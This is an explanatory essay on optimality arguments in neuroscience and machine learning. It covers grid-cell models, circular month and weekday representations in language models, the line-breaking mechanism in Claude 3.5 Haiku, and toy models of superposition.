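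In 2012 Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made the same charge against Bayesian theories of the mind and brain, which treat behaviour as the best inference from uncertain evidence. A modeller with enough freedom to choose the prior beliefs, the noise and the penalty for each error can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater, Dennis Norris and Alexandre Pouget replied that Bowers and Davis had misunderstood how researchers use these models. They argued that the Bayesian framework is a set of tools that no single experiment could refute, but that a particular model built with it can fail. This is a fair defence of models whose assumptions have independent support. It does not defend models whose assumptions a modeller adjusted until they fit, because every design is the best one for some objective. For example, a neuron with a gain of 2.5 is optimal if the objective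 is to have a gain as close as possible to 2.5.

Even a reasonable objective chosen in advance may predict the same property as competing objectives. For example, normalization has six proposed uses, so finding it in a brain area does not show which of them matters there.

The optimum may also be too flat to test. Wajnerman Paz describes David Attwell and Simon Laughlin's calculation of how a group of neurons can represent 100 different conditions using the least energy. If each condition has its own cell, the group needs 100 cells. If each condition corresponds to a pair of active cells, 15 are enough, because 15 cells form 105 pairs. Let R be the energy a cell uses at rest and A the extra energy it uses when active. A rises with the firing rate, from about R at 0.62 spikes per second to 6.4R at 4 and 64R at 40. The total energy used, in units of R, is as follows.

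| Active cells per condition | Cells needed | Cost at 0.62 spikes/s | Cost at 4 spikes/s | Cost at 40 spikes/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 | 106.4 | 164 |
| 2 | 15 | 17 | 27.8 | 143 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 | 29.2 | 202 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 34.6 | 265 |

At the lowest firing rate, three and four active cells use the same amount of energy, so the theory doesn't predict one over the other. At 4 spikes per second, two active cells use the least energy, but three use only 5 per cent more, a difference that might be too small for selection to have much effect. The shift towards fewer active cells at higher rates is a better test of the theory than the number found at any one rate.

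### Optimality as a matter of degree

Real neurons are rarely exactly at an optimum, and theorists often judge by eye whether they are close enough. Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, replace this judgement with a calculation. They treat optimality as a Bayesian prior, which is a statement of how probable each design is before anyone has looked at the data:

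P(θ) ∝ exp(β · U(θ))

As before, θ stands for the neuron's properties and U for how well they meet the objective. The number β sets the strength of the prior. Suppose there are three possible designs with utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. When β is 0, they are equally probable. When β is 2, their probabilities are about 9, 24 and 67 per cent, and when β is 10, the best design has a probability of more than 99 per cent.

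The researchers combine this prior with recordings and find the value of β that makes the recordings most probable. If that value fits the recordings no better than zero does, there is no evidence that the system is optimized for the proposed objective. Otherwise, they convert β into a normalized utility, on which 0 is the average utility of randomly chosen designs and 1 is the optimum. If the objective has an unknown parameter, such as the penalty for each spike, they estimate it along with β instead of adjusting it by hand.

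They applied the method to 250 receptive fields that Dario Ringach had measured in the macaque visual cortex, with sparseness as the objective. To set a threshold, they generated a million random filters and found the level of sparseness that only 5 per cent of them exceeded. Of the 250 fields, 204 passed. The normalized utility of the whole set was 0.69, but this average covered three quite different groups:

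| Receptive fields in group | Normalized utility |
|---|---|
| 135 | 0.94 |
| 95 | 0.52 |
| 20 | about 0 |

Sparse coding therefore describes about half of these cells very well and a few not at all. The low scores do not necessarily count against the theory, because optimizing a population as a whole can leave some of its members less sparse than they could be. The high scores show that the fields are far sparser than random filters, but they do not establish that sparseness is the reason for the fields' shape, since another objective might favour similar fields.

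The method can also provide evidence against an objective. In 117 rat ganglion cells, Młynarski and colleagues tested predictive coding, in which a cell signals the difference between the present light and a prediction from the recent past. The normalized utility was 0.85. When they instead tested the objective of sending as much information as possible about the light at each instant, β was negative, meaning that the cells tended away from the designs that best serve that objective. They also warn that the more flexible the objective, the easier it is to find a system optimal. Their method measures how well an objective fits, but the theorist still has to find a reason for choosing it.

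### The grid cell dispute

Grid cells are in the entorhinal cortex, which sends input to the hippocampus. A place cell may fire in only one part of a room, but a grid cell fires at many points, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. Theorists call the lattice hexagonal because each point has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells come in groups called modules. Cells in the same module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts, and the lattice spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next.

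Many researchers think grid cells serve path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. Yoram Burak and Ila Fiete showed how this could work in *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008). In their model, the animal's velocity signals shift a pattern of activity across a network of neurons. But in models of this kind, researchers choose the connections by hand to make the pattern hexagonal, so the result can't show that hexagons are best.

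In 2018 Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei, and separately Andrea Banino and colleagues, instead trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back to one another, to work out position from velocity. Both groups found grid-like units, which suggested that grids are the best solution to the task. But Cueva and Wei's grids were mostly square, and *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) found that Banino's units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

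Sorscher and colleagues, who had published a first version of their theory in 2019, trained networks that did form hexagonal grids. Each network had to output its position as the activity of simulated place cells. The hexagonal grids formed only when the target place cells had an inhibitory surround, so that their activity dipped below zero around each field, and the network's own units could not have negative activity.

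The theory explains why. With these targets, the most useful patterns for the network are waves of one particular spacing, running in any direction, and many combinations of them reproduce the targets equally well. The ban on negative activity favors a hexagonal pattern because it distorts that pattern less than a square one. Three waves of height 1, with directions 60 degrees apart, add up to a pattern that peaks at 3 on a hexagonal lattice and never falls below −1.5. Two such waves at right angles make a square pattern that ranges from −2 to 2. Scaled to the same variance as the square pattern, the hexagonal pattern falls only to about −1.2.

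Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Fiete (the co-author of the hand-built model) doubted that path integration had much to do with the formation of grids. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), they trained more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, learning algorithms and targets. Most could track position to within 10 centimetres in an arena 2.2 metres wide, but few formed grids. This was true even though the researchers mostly used settings close to those that had worked before, and counted a network as a possible success if a single unit looked grid-like.

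Whether grids appeared depended mostly on the choice of target. Networks trained to report coordinates, or the activity of place cells with plain bell-shaped fields, tracked position without forming grids. Grids appeared reliably only when the place cells' fields had one narrow kind of inhibitory surround. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the earlier papers' code used a different formula for the surround than the papers described, and that the published formula did not produce grids. In a search of 1,086 runs with related formulas, one run did better than the usual grid-forming networks, but two runs that differed from it only in random seed did poorly.

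The networks also did not predict the details of real grids. The grid spacing depended on the width the modellers had chosen for the target fields, and each network formed only one module. Real place fields vary in width, and many place cells have several fields. When Schaeffer and colleagues varied the targets in these ways, the networks tracked position just as accurately but formed no grids.

Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory specifies when grids should appear, and that hexagons are best for any network that must produce fairly narrow place fields with surrounds while keeping its activity low and non-negative. On their view, a network trained to report coordinates is therefore not a counterexample. They interpret the surround as grid cells exciting place cells for the current position and inhibiting those for nearby positions. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered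 in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that networks trained to path-integrate almost never learn grids unless researchers insert them by means unrelated to path integration.

The experiments support Schaeffer's group in rejecting the simple claim that path integration makes grids optimal. Sorscher's conditional claim holds up better, though grids did not always form even under the right conditions. Its weak point is the surround, because Dorrell and Whittington (2026) report in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* that plain bell-shaped curves fit real place cells better than curves with a surround. They are less worried that grids appear only in a narrow range of settings, since the brain could be using those settings. A reviewer of their article objected that modellers who look for a function while tuning the settings will tend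 to tweak the model until it gives the answer they want. Dorrell and Whittington replied that every theory has settings or assumptions to fit, and that the remedy is to vary them systematically and state where the theory holds.

They think the best evidence for path integration is the way the lattices within a module are shifted copies of one another. For a code that only has to identify positions, this is a poor design, because two points that one cell confuses are confused by every cell in the module. For path integration it is very convenient. If an animal steps north, the next cell to fire is always the one whose lattice lies one step north of the current cell's, wherever the animal happens to be. In calculations with few neurons, the best code depended on two things:

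| What the objective rewards | Identifying position only | Path integration as well |
|---|---|---|
| Moving codes further apart, even if they are already distinct | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Separating only the codes that are still easy to confuse | Cells with several scattered fields | Several modules of grid cells |

When there were more neurons than positions, place cells were best in every case. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are the most efficient code that also supports path integration. But they know of only two models in which the best solution has several modules, and both use an objective that they and their colleagues introduced because earlier objectives had produced only one module. Their theory also predicts regular lattices in three dimensions, whereas experimenters have found irregularly scattered fields in animals moving through three-dimensional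 space. In their response to reviewers, they point to new evidence that these fields may be regular within two-dimensional slices.

Other experiments suggest that, for path integration, the grid units in some trained networks are only by-products. Two groups found that networks of the standard recurrent design could track position without their grid units. Units with striped patterns seem to do the tracking, each following movement along one direction. According to an analysis by Tianhao Chu and colleagues, the network then combines the stripes into grids because the training target rewards grids. Mice, by contrast, became worse at path integration when Mariana Gil and colleagues disrupted their grid cells in 2018 while largely sparing other cells that respond to location. The manipulation was not perfectly precise, and Dorrell and Whittington agreed, after criticism from reviewers, that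 they had overstated this kind of evidence.

### Tests for a normative claim

These cases suggest seven tests for anyone who claims that a system has a property because the property is optimal.

1. The theorist fixes the objective, constraints and inputs without using the property they are meant to explain. Laughlin did this by measuring scenery. The spacing of grids in trained networks fails, because it follows from a width that the modeller picked.
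2. Rival objectives predict something different. Hexagonal lattices are weak evidence for path integration, especially as Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, report grid-like units in networks trained on tasks that have nothing to do with space. The shifted lattices within a module are stronger evidence.
3. The optimum is steep enough, and the number of equally good solutions small enough, for the prediction to be wrong. Attwell and Laughlin's calculation passes at 40 spikes per second and fails at 0.62.
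4. The result survives reasonable changes to the model, including a new random seed, and the theorist reports the changes that it does not survive.
5. The theory accounts for the system's main features together. Efficient coding has yet to do this for the retina's many types of ganglion cell.
6. It correctly predicts something nobody had measured, preferably how the property varies with the inputs or constraints, as with the receptive fields for ground and sky in the mouse retina.
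7. Disrupting the property makes the system worse at the proposed objective. Without this, the property could be a by-product even if it passes the other six tests. Even a pass does not show that the property arose for that reason.

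## Why do language models place the months in a circle, and do they use it?

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the network's layers then change as they process the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers, so each token is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues found that the months form a circle inside such models, as do the days of the week, both in calendar order.

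Researchers use principal component analysis to see the circle. The first principal component is the direction in which a set of points is most spread out, the second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. When researchers plot the months along the first few components, the months form a circle.

Where the circle of months comes from and whether the model uses it are separate questions. The circle looks suited to calendar arithmetic, since a model could add six months to August by moving halfway around it. But that doesn't show that the model uses it this way. Grid units in trained networks also looked suited to navigation, and some networks could navigate without them.

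### From word counts to waves

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle from how often words appear near each other. The proof concerns word embedding models such as word2vec, which are older and much simpler than language models. Word embedding models of this kind give each word one vector, whatever the context, and learn only from pairs of words that occur close together.

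Let P_ij be the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of i and j, and let P_i and P_j be the frequencies of the two words. If words occurred independently of one another, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The association between two words measures the departure from this:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

It is 0 for words that meet as often as chance would have it, and 1 for words that meet three times as often.

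Earlier work by Karkada and others had shown that training word2vec is roughly equivalent to looking for vectors whose inner products reproduce the table M. (The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries.) The best solution can be calculated from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one for each word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by M, by a factor called its eigenvalue. Each dimension of the trained embedding contains one eigenvector, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. A model with 1,000 dimensions uses the 1,000 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

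The theory's main assumption is a symmetry in which the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are, so January and March are as closely associated as June and August. For a smaller example, suppose each of the four seasons has an association of 1 with itself, 0.4 with each neighbouring season and 0.2 with the opposite one. The matrix of these associations has the following eigenvectors.

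| Pattern | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| One cycle a year | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| One cycle a year, shifted by a season | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Two cycles a year | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |

The constant pattern moves all the seasons by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the shape. The two yearly patterns, after scaling, place the seasons on a circle, with spring at (0.63, 0), summer at (0, 0.63), autumn at (−0.63, 0) and winter at (0, −0.63). The last pattern moves the seasons alternately up and down by 0.32 in a third dimension, which bends the circle into the rim of a saddle. Other values for the associations would change the sizes of these patterns but not the patterns themselves, because any table in which association depends only on distance around a loop has sine and cosine waves as its eigenvectors.

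For the months, Karkada and colleagues found that association falls off roughly exponentially with distance. This gives the size of each wave:

a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²)), with k_n = πn

Here n is the number of cycles per year, and σ measures how slowly the association fades, on a scale where a year has length 2. With σ = 1, the first three sizes are about 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15. Variance is proportional to the square of the size, so the yearly wave accounts for about 59 per cent of the total and the twice-yearly wave for 16 per cent. A plot of the two leading components therefore shows a plain circle, and the ripples appear only when a third is added. The ripples would be larger relative to the circle if the association faded faster. With σ = 0.2, or a little over a month, the second wave would be 74 per cent as large as the first, compared with 52 per cent when σ = 1. The formula is exact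 only in the limit of many evenly spaced words, so it is approximate for twelve months.

Years do not wrap around, which changes the waves. With σ = 1, the slowest wave completes only about two thirds of a cycle between the first year and the last, so the years form an open curve instead of a ring.

### How well does the prediction fit?

Karkada and colleagues trained embeddings for the 25,000 most common words in a 2.7-billion-word text from English Wikipedia. They estimated σ from the word counts, then predicted the shape of the embeddings, much as Laughlin predicted a fly neuron's response from measurements of scenery. The predicted curves closely matched the real ones for the months and for the years from 1700 to 2020. When they treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, all 365 dates also fell on the predicted curves.

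The theory matches the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but not their absolute size. Its simple version assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the eigenvalues in the real table are negative. The researchers also had to leave "May" out when they computed the principal components, because its use as a verb pulls it off the circle. The curve for the years has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia covers those years so heavily that the symmetry the theory assumes fails there.

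The theory also explains why linear probes can predict the date of a historical event, or the latitude and longitude of a place, from a language model's activations, as Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had shown. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a representation's entries, with the weights fitted to predict some quantity. If the representation consists of waves, the probe adds up waves to approximate a straight line. For evenly spaced points, the best sum of five waves leaves about 11 per cent of the variation unexplained, and the best sum of ten leaves about 6 per cent, so doubling the number of components roughly halves the squared error. For the years 1900 to 2020, the error on the years used to fit the probe fell at the predicted rate as components were added. On the other years, the error rose sharply when the number of components approached the number of training years, as it usually does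 when a model begins to overfit.

Karkada and colleagues also set every association between two months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. The months still formed a circle in the right order in an embedding with 1,000 dimensions. This is consistent with the theory because the season affects many other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" the reverse, so each month's position can be recovered from the words that occur near it. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while only 144 entries are deleted, so with enough seasonal words the deletion barely disturbs the leading waves.

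This experiment edited the table of associations rather than retraining a model on text with the sentences removed. Chiang and colleagues had done that kind of retraining in 2020 for analogies such as king and queen, and the analogies also survived.

The proof applies to word embeddings, where training is close to a problem with a known solution. It doesn't cover transformers, the networks behind modern language models, in which the representation of a word changes with its context. For the months and years, the theory has been compared with only one large model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, whose internal curves have the predicted shape. But Gemma processes numbers digit by digit, so years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have similar representations, which the theory does not predict. However, "May" rejoins the circle in Gemma when the prompt makes clear that it is a month. Pairwise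 word statistics probably explain much of the shape in large models, but this conclusion is based on observed similarities rather than a proof.

### Networks that do arithmetic on a circle

There is another way to derive a circle, which starts from a task instead of from text. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so that 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. Neel Nanda and colleagues, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113 and worked out what it had learned. The network represented each number as an angle on several circles, one for each of a handful of frequencies. It then combined the angles using identities from trigonometry, such as

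cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

and favoured the answer whose angle matched the sum. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in the same year that modest changes to the architecture can produce a different algorithm that also uses circles, so a circle does not reveal which procedure a network follows.

Depen Morwani and colleagues, in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2024), asked why training produces waves. The margin is the gap between a network's score for the right answer and its highest score for a wrong one, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. Under certain conditions, training with a small penalty on large weights leads towards the largest possible margin. They proved that, in a simple network with one hidden layer, the largest margin for modular addition requires each hidden unit to respond to a wave of a single frequency.

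The clock shows why several frequencies help. Suppose the score for each answer is the cosine of its angle from the true sum. The right answer scores 1 and the hours on either side of it score 0.87, a margin of 0.13. If a second wave that goes around five times as fast gets half the weight, the right answer still scores 1, but the neighbouring hours fall to 0. The best wrong answers are now two hours away and score 0.5, so the margin rises to 0.5.

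A language model might place the months in a circle because of which words occur together in text, or because it has to add months.

### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model answered every question correctly when the answer fell within the same calendar year, but only 55 per cent when the answer ran past December. This is a first clue that the model may not use the circle to find the answer, because on a circle passing December should be no harder than passing June.

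The researchers mainly used activation patching, a causal intervention in which they ran a network on two inputs, copied an activation from one run into the other and observed the output. Copying a whole activation would transfer too much information, so they trained a search program to find a small set of directions, eight for the months, that carried only one piece of it. Copying the part that carries the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December", because the interval is still two months.

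The researchers used these copies to locate the calculation. Llama has 32 layers, numbered from 0, and each contains a feed-forward block, a bank of units that processes the activation at each token separately. Just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, swapping only the starting month worked 93 per cent of the time, and swapping only the interval worked 98 per cent of the time. Just after the block, swapping the starting month mostly failed, but swapping the answer worked 85 per cent of the time, so something in the block had combined the two inputs. The same happened for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

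They then copied activations between different kinds of question. When they patched the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the fourteenth month counted from January. This worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without intervention. In the other direction, they patched activations from "six months after August" into an addition problem, and the model produced 14. It gave the predicted sum in more than 60 per cent of these trials, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, and never gave a month.

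Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but patching them into an addition problem produced different numbers. So at layer 18, the model has not yet wrapped the sum around the year. When Llama gave a wrong answer to a question such as "twenty months after October", patching often showed that it had correctly reached 30 but failed to convert it to a month. These transfers are stronger evidence than the swaps within a task, because the search program looked for directions in each task separately and never trained on copies between tasks.

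About 0.2 per cent of that block's units, 28 in all, do most of its computation. The researchers selected them by how strongly they write to the directions that represent the sum, using a cut-off chosen by eye. They then ran the model with these units set to zero, and again with all the block's other units set to zero.

| Task | Accuracy, unchanged model | Without the 28 units | With only the 28 units |
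|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, up to 7 days ahead | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Months, up to 12 months ahead | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Hours, up to 24 hours ahead | 93% | 51% | 81% |
| Addition of numbers up to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% |

The 28 units use circles, but not the circle of months, which would have a period of 12. The units fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The period-2 units register whether the sum is odd or even, the period-10 units register its last digit, and together the groups identify the number. When the researchers silenced just the two period-2 units, the model gave more probability to months next to the right one.

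Feucht and colleagues also fitted probes for these periods on ordinary addition and used them to change the model's answers about months. This worked on average but failed for some questions, and they had to make the signal ten times its natural size, so other parts of the model evidently contribute to the answer. It is unknown how Llama converts 14 to "February". It is also unclear how it numbers the weekdays; Monday behaved like 5 in the patching experiments.

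The circle of months looks like a by-product in this calculation. It appears at the word "August" in every layer, but at the position where the model works out the answer, probes don't reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, after the addition. Anyone reasoning from the best way to do modular addition would have predicted the wrong mechanism. The derivation by Morwani and colleagues assumes a network trained only on that task, whereas Llama was trained to predict all kinds of text, in which ordinary sums are presumably far more common than calendar problems. Reusing one adding circuit may be a good solution to that broader objective, but Feucht and colleagues do not derive this result, and they studied only one model.

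### Does the circle affect anything else?

The circle might still matter to the final answer even if the addition doesn't use it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), at layer 28 of the same model, well after the sum is complete. They averaged the activations for each answer, drew a smooth curve through the averages and replaced the model's activation with points along it. As they moved along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they moved in a straight line instead, the probability jumped between non-adjacent days and sometimes went to unrelated words.

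So activations near the output control the answer, and the curve is a better path through them than a straight line. But some points on the curve may not mean anything. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations at layer 2 around the weekday circle in equal steps. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and abruptly between days, as if the ring were seven separate states. At layer 28 the changes were smoother, consistent with what Wurgaft and colleagues had seen.

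Gupta and colleagues found little evidence that the gaps between days on the ring represent the time of day. Engels and colleagues had reported that "early" and "late" shift a day towards its neighbours. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this, but the shift was at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and adding "very rainy" shifted the representation by a similar amount. When they gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation along the ring, the predicted hour hardly changed. A move of the same size in a direction outside the ring changed it by one or two hours. These results fit the account by Karkada and colleagues, which predicts where words lie but does not require the space between them to represent anything.

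### A curve that a model does use

The evidence that a model computes with a curve is much better in another case. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku handles text in which every line has a maximum width. To predict where a line ends, the model needs the number of characters already in the line, the line width and the length of the next word. It receives none of these directly, because its input is a sequence of token numbers.

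In one example, the lines are 50 characters wide, the current line has 42 characters, and the next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. The model correctly predicts a line break in four stages.

1. In the first two layers, several attention heads estimate the number of characters since the last line break. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each of these heads makes a rough estimate from the number of tokens and their lengths, and the estimates add up to a more accurate one.
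2. Other heads compare this count with the width of the previous lines.
3. The result is an estimate of the number of characters left.
4. The model compares that with the length of the word it expects next. It represents the two quantities in directions almost at right angles, so a flat boundary is enough to separate "fits" from "does not fit".

The model represents the count along a twisting curve. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation between the averages. Ten features, each active over its own range of counts, divide up the curve much as place cells divide up a track. A linear probe could also read the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, so someone who used only the probe might have concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line.

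The comparison in the second stage would not work if the count and the width were positions on a line. An attention head compares two tokens by taking the inner product of vectors computed from them. On a line, this would be the count times the width, which keeps growing as the count rises and has no peak near the end of the line of text. On a circle, the inner product is the cosine of the angle between the two positions, which is largest when they match. Rotating one of them first moves the peak, so that the head responds most strongly when, say, eight characters remain. The heads in Claude do something very similar, twisting the curve for the count until each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The similarity between matching counts and widths is at most about 0.25 before the twist, and nearly 1 at the chosen offset after it. One head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters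 from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

Interventions support this account. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions representing the count from an early layer, the model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. Substituting the average activation for a different count changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only those six dimensions. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) similarly reports that removing the count directions at layer 5 increased line-breaking errors, especially for wide lines, while removing random directions did not.

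The researchers also used what they had learned about the mechanism to fool the model. Some of the counting heads attend to the symbols "@@", which mark the start of a section in files that list changes to computer code. Inserting these symbols into the aluminium example drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive pairs came mainly from code, and many of them also drew the heads' attention away from the line break.

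### Two explanations for the ripples

The curve for the character count has ripples, like the curves for months and years. The ripples help distinguish nearby counts. If the counts lie on a circle at 2 degrees per character, a mismatch of five characters lowers the similarity only from 1 to 0.985, too little to be useful. If half the similarity comes from a second, faster wave that turns 10 degrees per character, the same mismatch lowers it to 0.81. But the faster wave also makes some distant counts look more similar. The similarity falls to about −0.1 at a mismatch of 18 characters, then climbs back to 0.65 at 36, where the faster wave has completed a full turn. Gurnee and colleagues found rebounds of this kind, which they call ringing, throughout the model's representations of counts.

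The researchers explain the ripples as optimal packing. Ideally, the representation of each count would resemble those of its neighbours and be unrelated to all the others, but that would take about 150 dimensions. When only a few dimensions are available, the best approximation keeps the leading eigenvectors of the ideal similarity matrix. These eigenvectors are waves, and dropping the higher-frequency ones produces the ripples. This packing is related to superposition, the encoding of more features than there are dimensions. In a simulation, the researchers confined 100 points to the surface of a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracting its near neighbours and repelling the rest. The points also settled into a rippled curve.

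Gurnee and colleagues use nearly the same mathematics as Karkada and colleagues. In both accounts, similarity depends on distance, so the solution consists of waves. The accounts differ in where the similarities come from. Karkada and colleagues derive them from how often words occur together, and in their account the faster waves would exist even if the model had unlimited dimensions, like the twice-yearly wave in the example of the seasons. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the similarities to the need to tell one count from another in a limited space. This explanation suits the character count better, because no token in the text is marked as the forty-second character of its line, so there is no table of word pairs from which to derive the curve.

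For months and years, either explanation could be right, and the shape alone cannot decide between them. Nor would it help much to vary the number of dimensions, since both accounts imply that extra dimensions add faster waves. A better experiment would train small language models on artificial text containing, say, 100 invented words with a fixed order. The experimenter would control two things separately:

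- how quickly the association between two of the words fades as they get further apart in the order
- how finely the model has to tell the words apart, for example by making a later token depend on which of two words comes first, either for every pair or only for pairs at least ten places apart.

Changing the second setting would have to leave the frequency of each pair of nearby tokens the same, so the rule for the later token would have to depend on combinations of three or more tokens. If pair statistics shape the curve, the ripples should follow the first setting, in the proportions given by the formula for a_n, and should not change with the second. If packing shapes it, the ripples should get stronger when the task requires finer distinctions, even though the pair frequencies are unchanged. Pair statistics could also matter most in the embeddings, and the task's requirements in the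 layers that make the comparison.

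## Does limited space explain how networks combine features?

Gurnee and colleagues attributed the ripples in the line-breaking model to a shortage of dimensions. Their explanation is part of a wider theory about features, which are properties of an input that a network represents as directions in its activation space. One feature might be that a text is in French, another that it mentions a dog. A layer with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model probably represents far more features than that. According to the theory, the model fits them in by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

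### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this idea in a very small network. Each input x is a list of n feature values. A value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n values into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct them using the same weights:

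h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU is the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable constants called biases. The column Wᵢ of the weight matrix is the direction of feature i. Training minimizes the average of

Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature i matters.

Without the ReLU, the best network gives the m most important features a dimension each and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the number of features it keeps depends on how sparse they are. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept two of them. At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

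### Two features in one dimension

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, in which a network has a single number h to store two equally important features. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other.

The network can store the first feature and always output 0 for the second, which is wrong whenever the second feature is active, so the average squared error is p. Alternatively, it can store both with opposite signs, as h = x₁ − x₂, and output ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Both outputs are then correct unless both features are active, in which case the features cancel and both outputs are wrong, so the average squared error is 2p². Storing both is therefore better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.02, compared with 0.1 for dropping a feature. If the network can also adjust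 its biases, both errors fall, and storing both is better only when p is below about 0.38.

The two features can share h only because of the ReLU. A linear readout of either feature from h explains at most half of its variance, however rare the features are. A researcher using only a linear probe might therefore conclude that a feature was largely missing, even though the network's next layer could recover it almost perfectly.

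Suppose that the second feature is I times as important as the first. Dropping it gives a loss of Ip and sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)p², so sharing is better than dropping it when I exceeds p/(1 − p). At p = 0.05, the network should drop the second feature if I is below about 0.05, drop the first if I is above 19, and share otherwise. The best code changes abruptly at each boundary because a quite different arrangement becomes better there. Elhage and colleagues calculated a diagram of the best codes for their own features, then trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance. The trained networks showed the same three regions with sharp boundaries.

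Later work supports the basic account. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a network that had to fit 32 features of decreasing importance into eight dimensions at 95 per cent sparsity. The network represented 22 and dropped the ten least important. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the loss that are tight when features are very sparse.

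### Polygons

The ReLU also explains the pentagon. When only one feature is active, it sends a signal to the output of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. If the overlap is negative, the ReLU removes the signal and no error results, but if the overlap is positive, the signal gets through. The network therefore does best when the directions are spread out, much like electric charges repelling one another on a sphere. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane have overlaps of −½, so the network recovers any one active feature exactly. If all three are equally active, they cancel, and the output is the same as if none were active.

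To see which arrangements occur in larger networks, Elhage and colleagues fitted 400 equally important features into 30 dimensions and measured each feature's share of a dimension:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. For each feature in an opposite pair, D is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. The features clustered at a few values of D, which correspond to regular shapes.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
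|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

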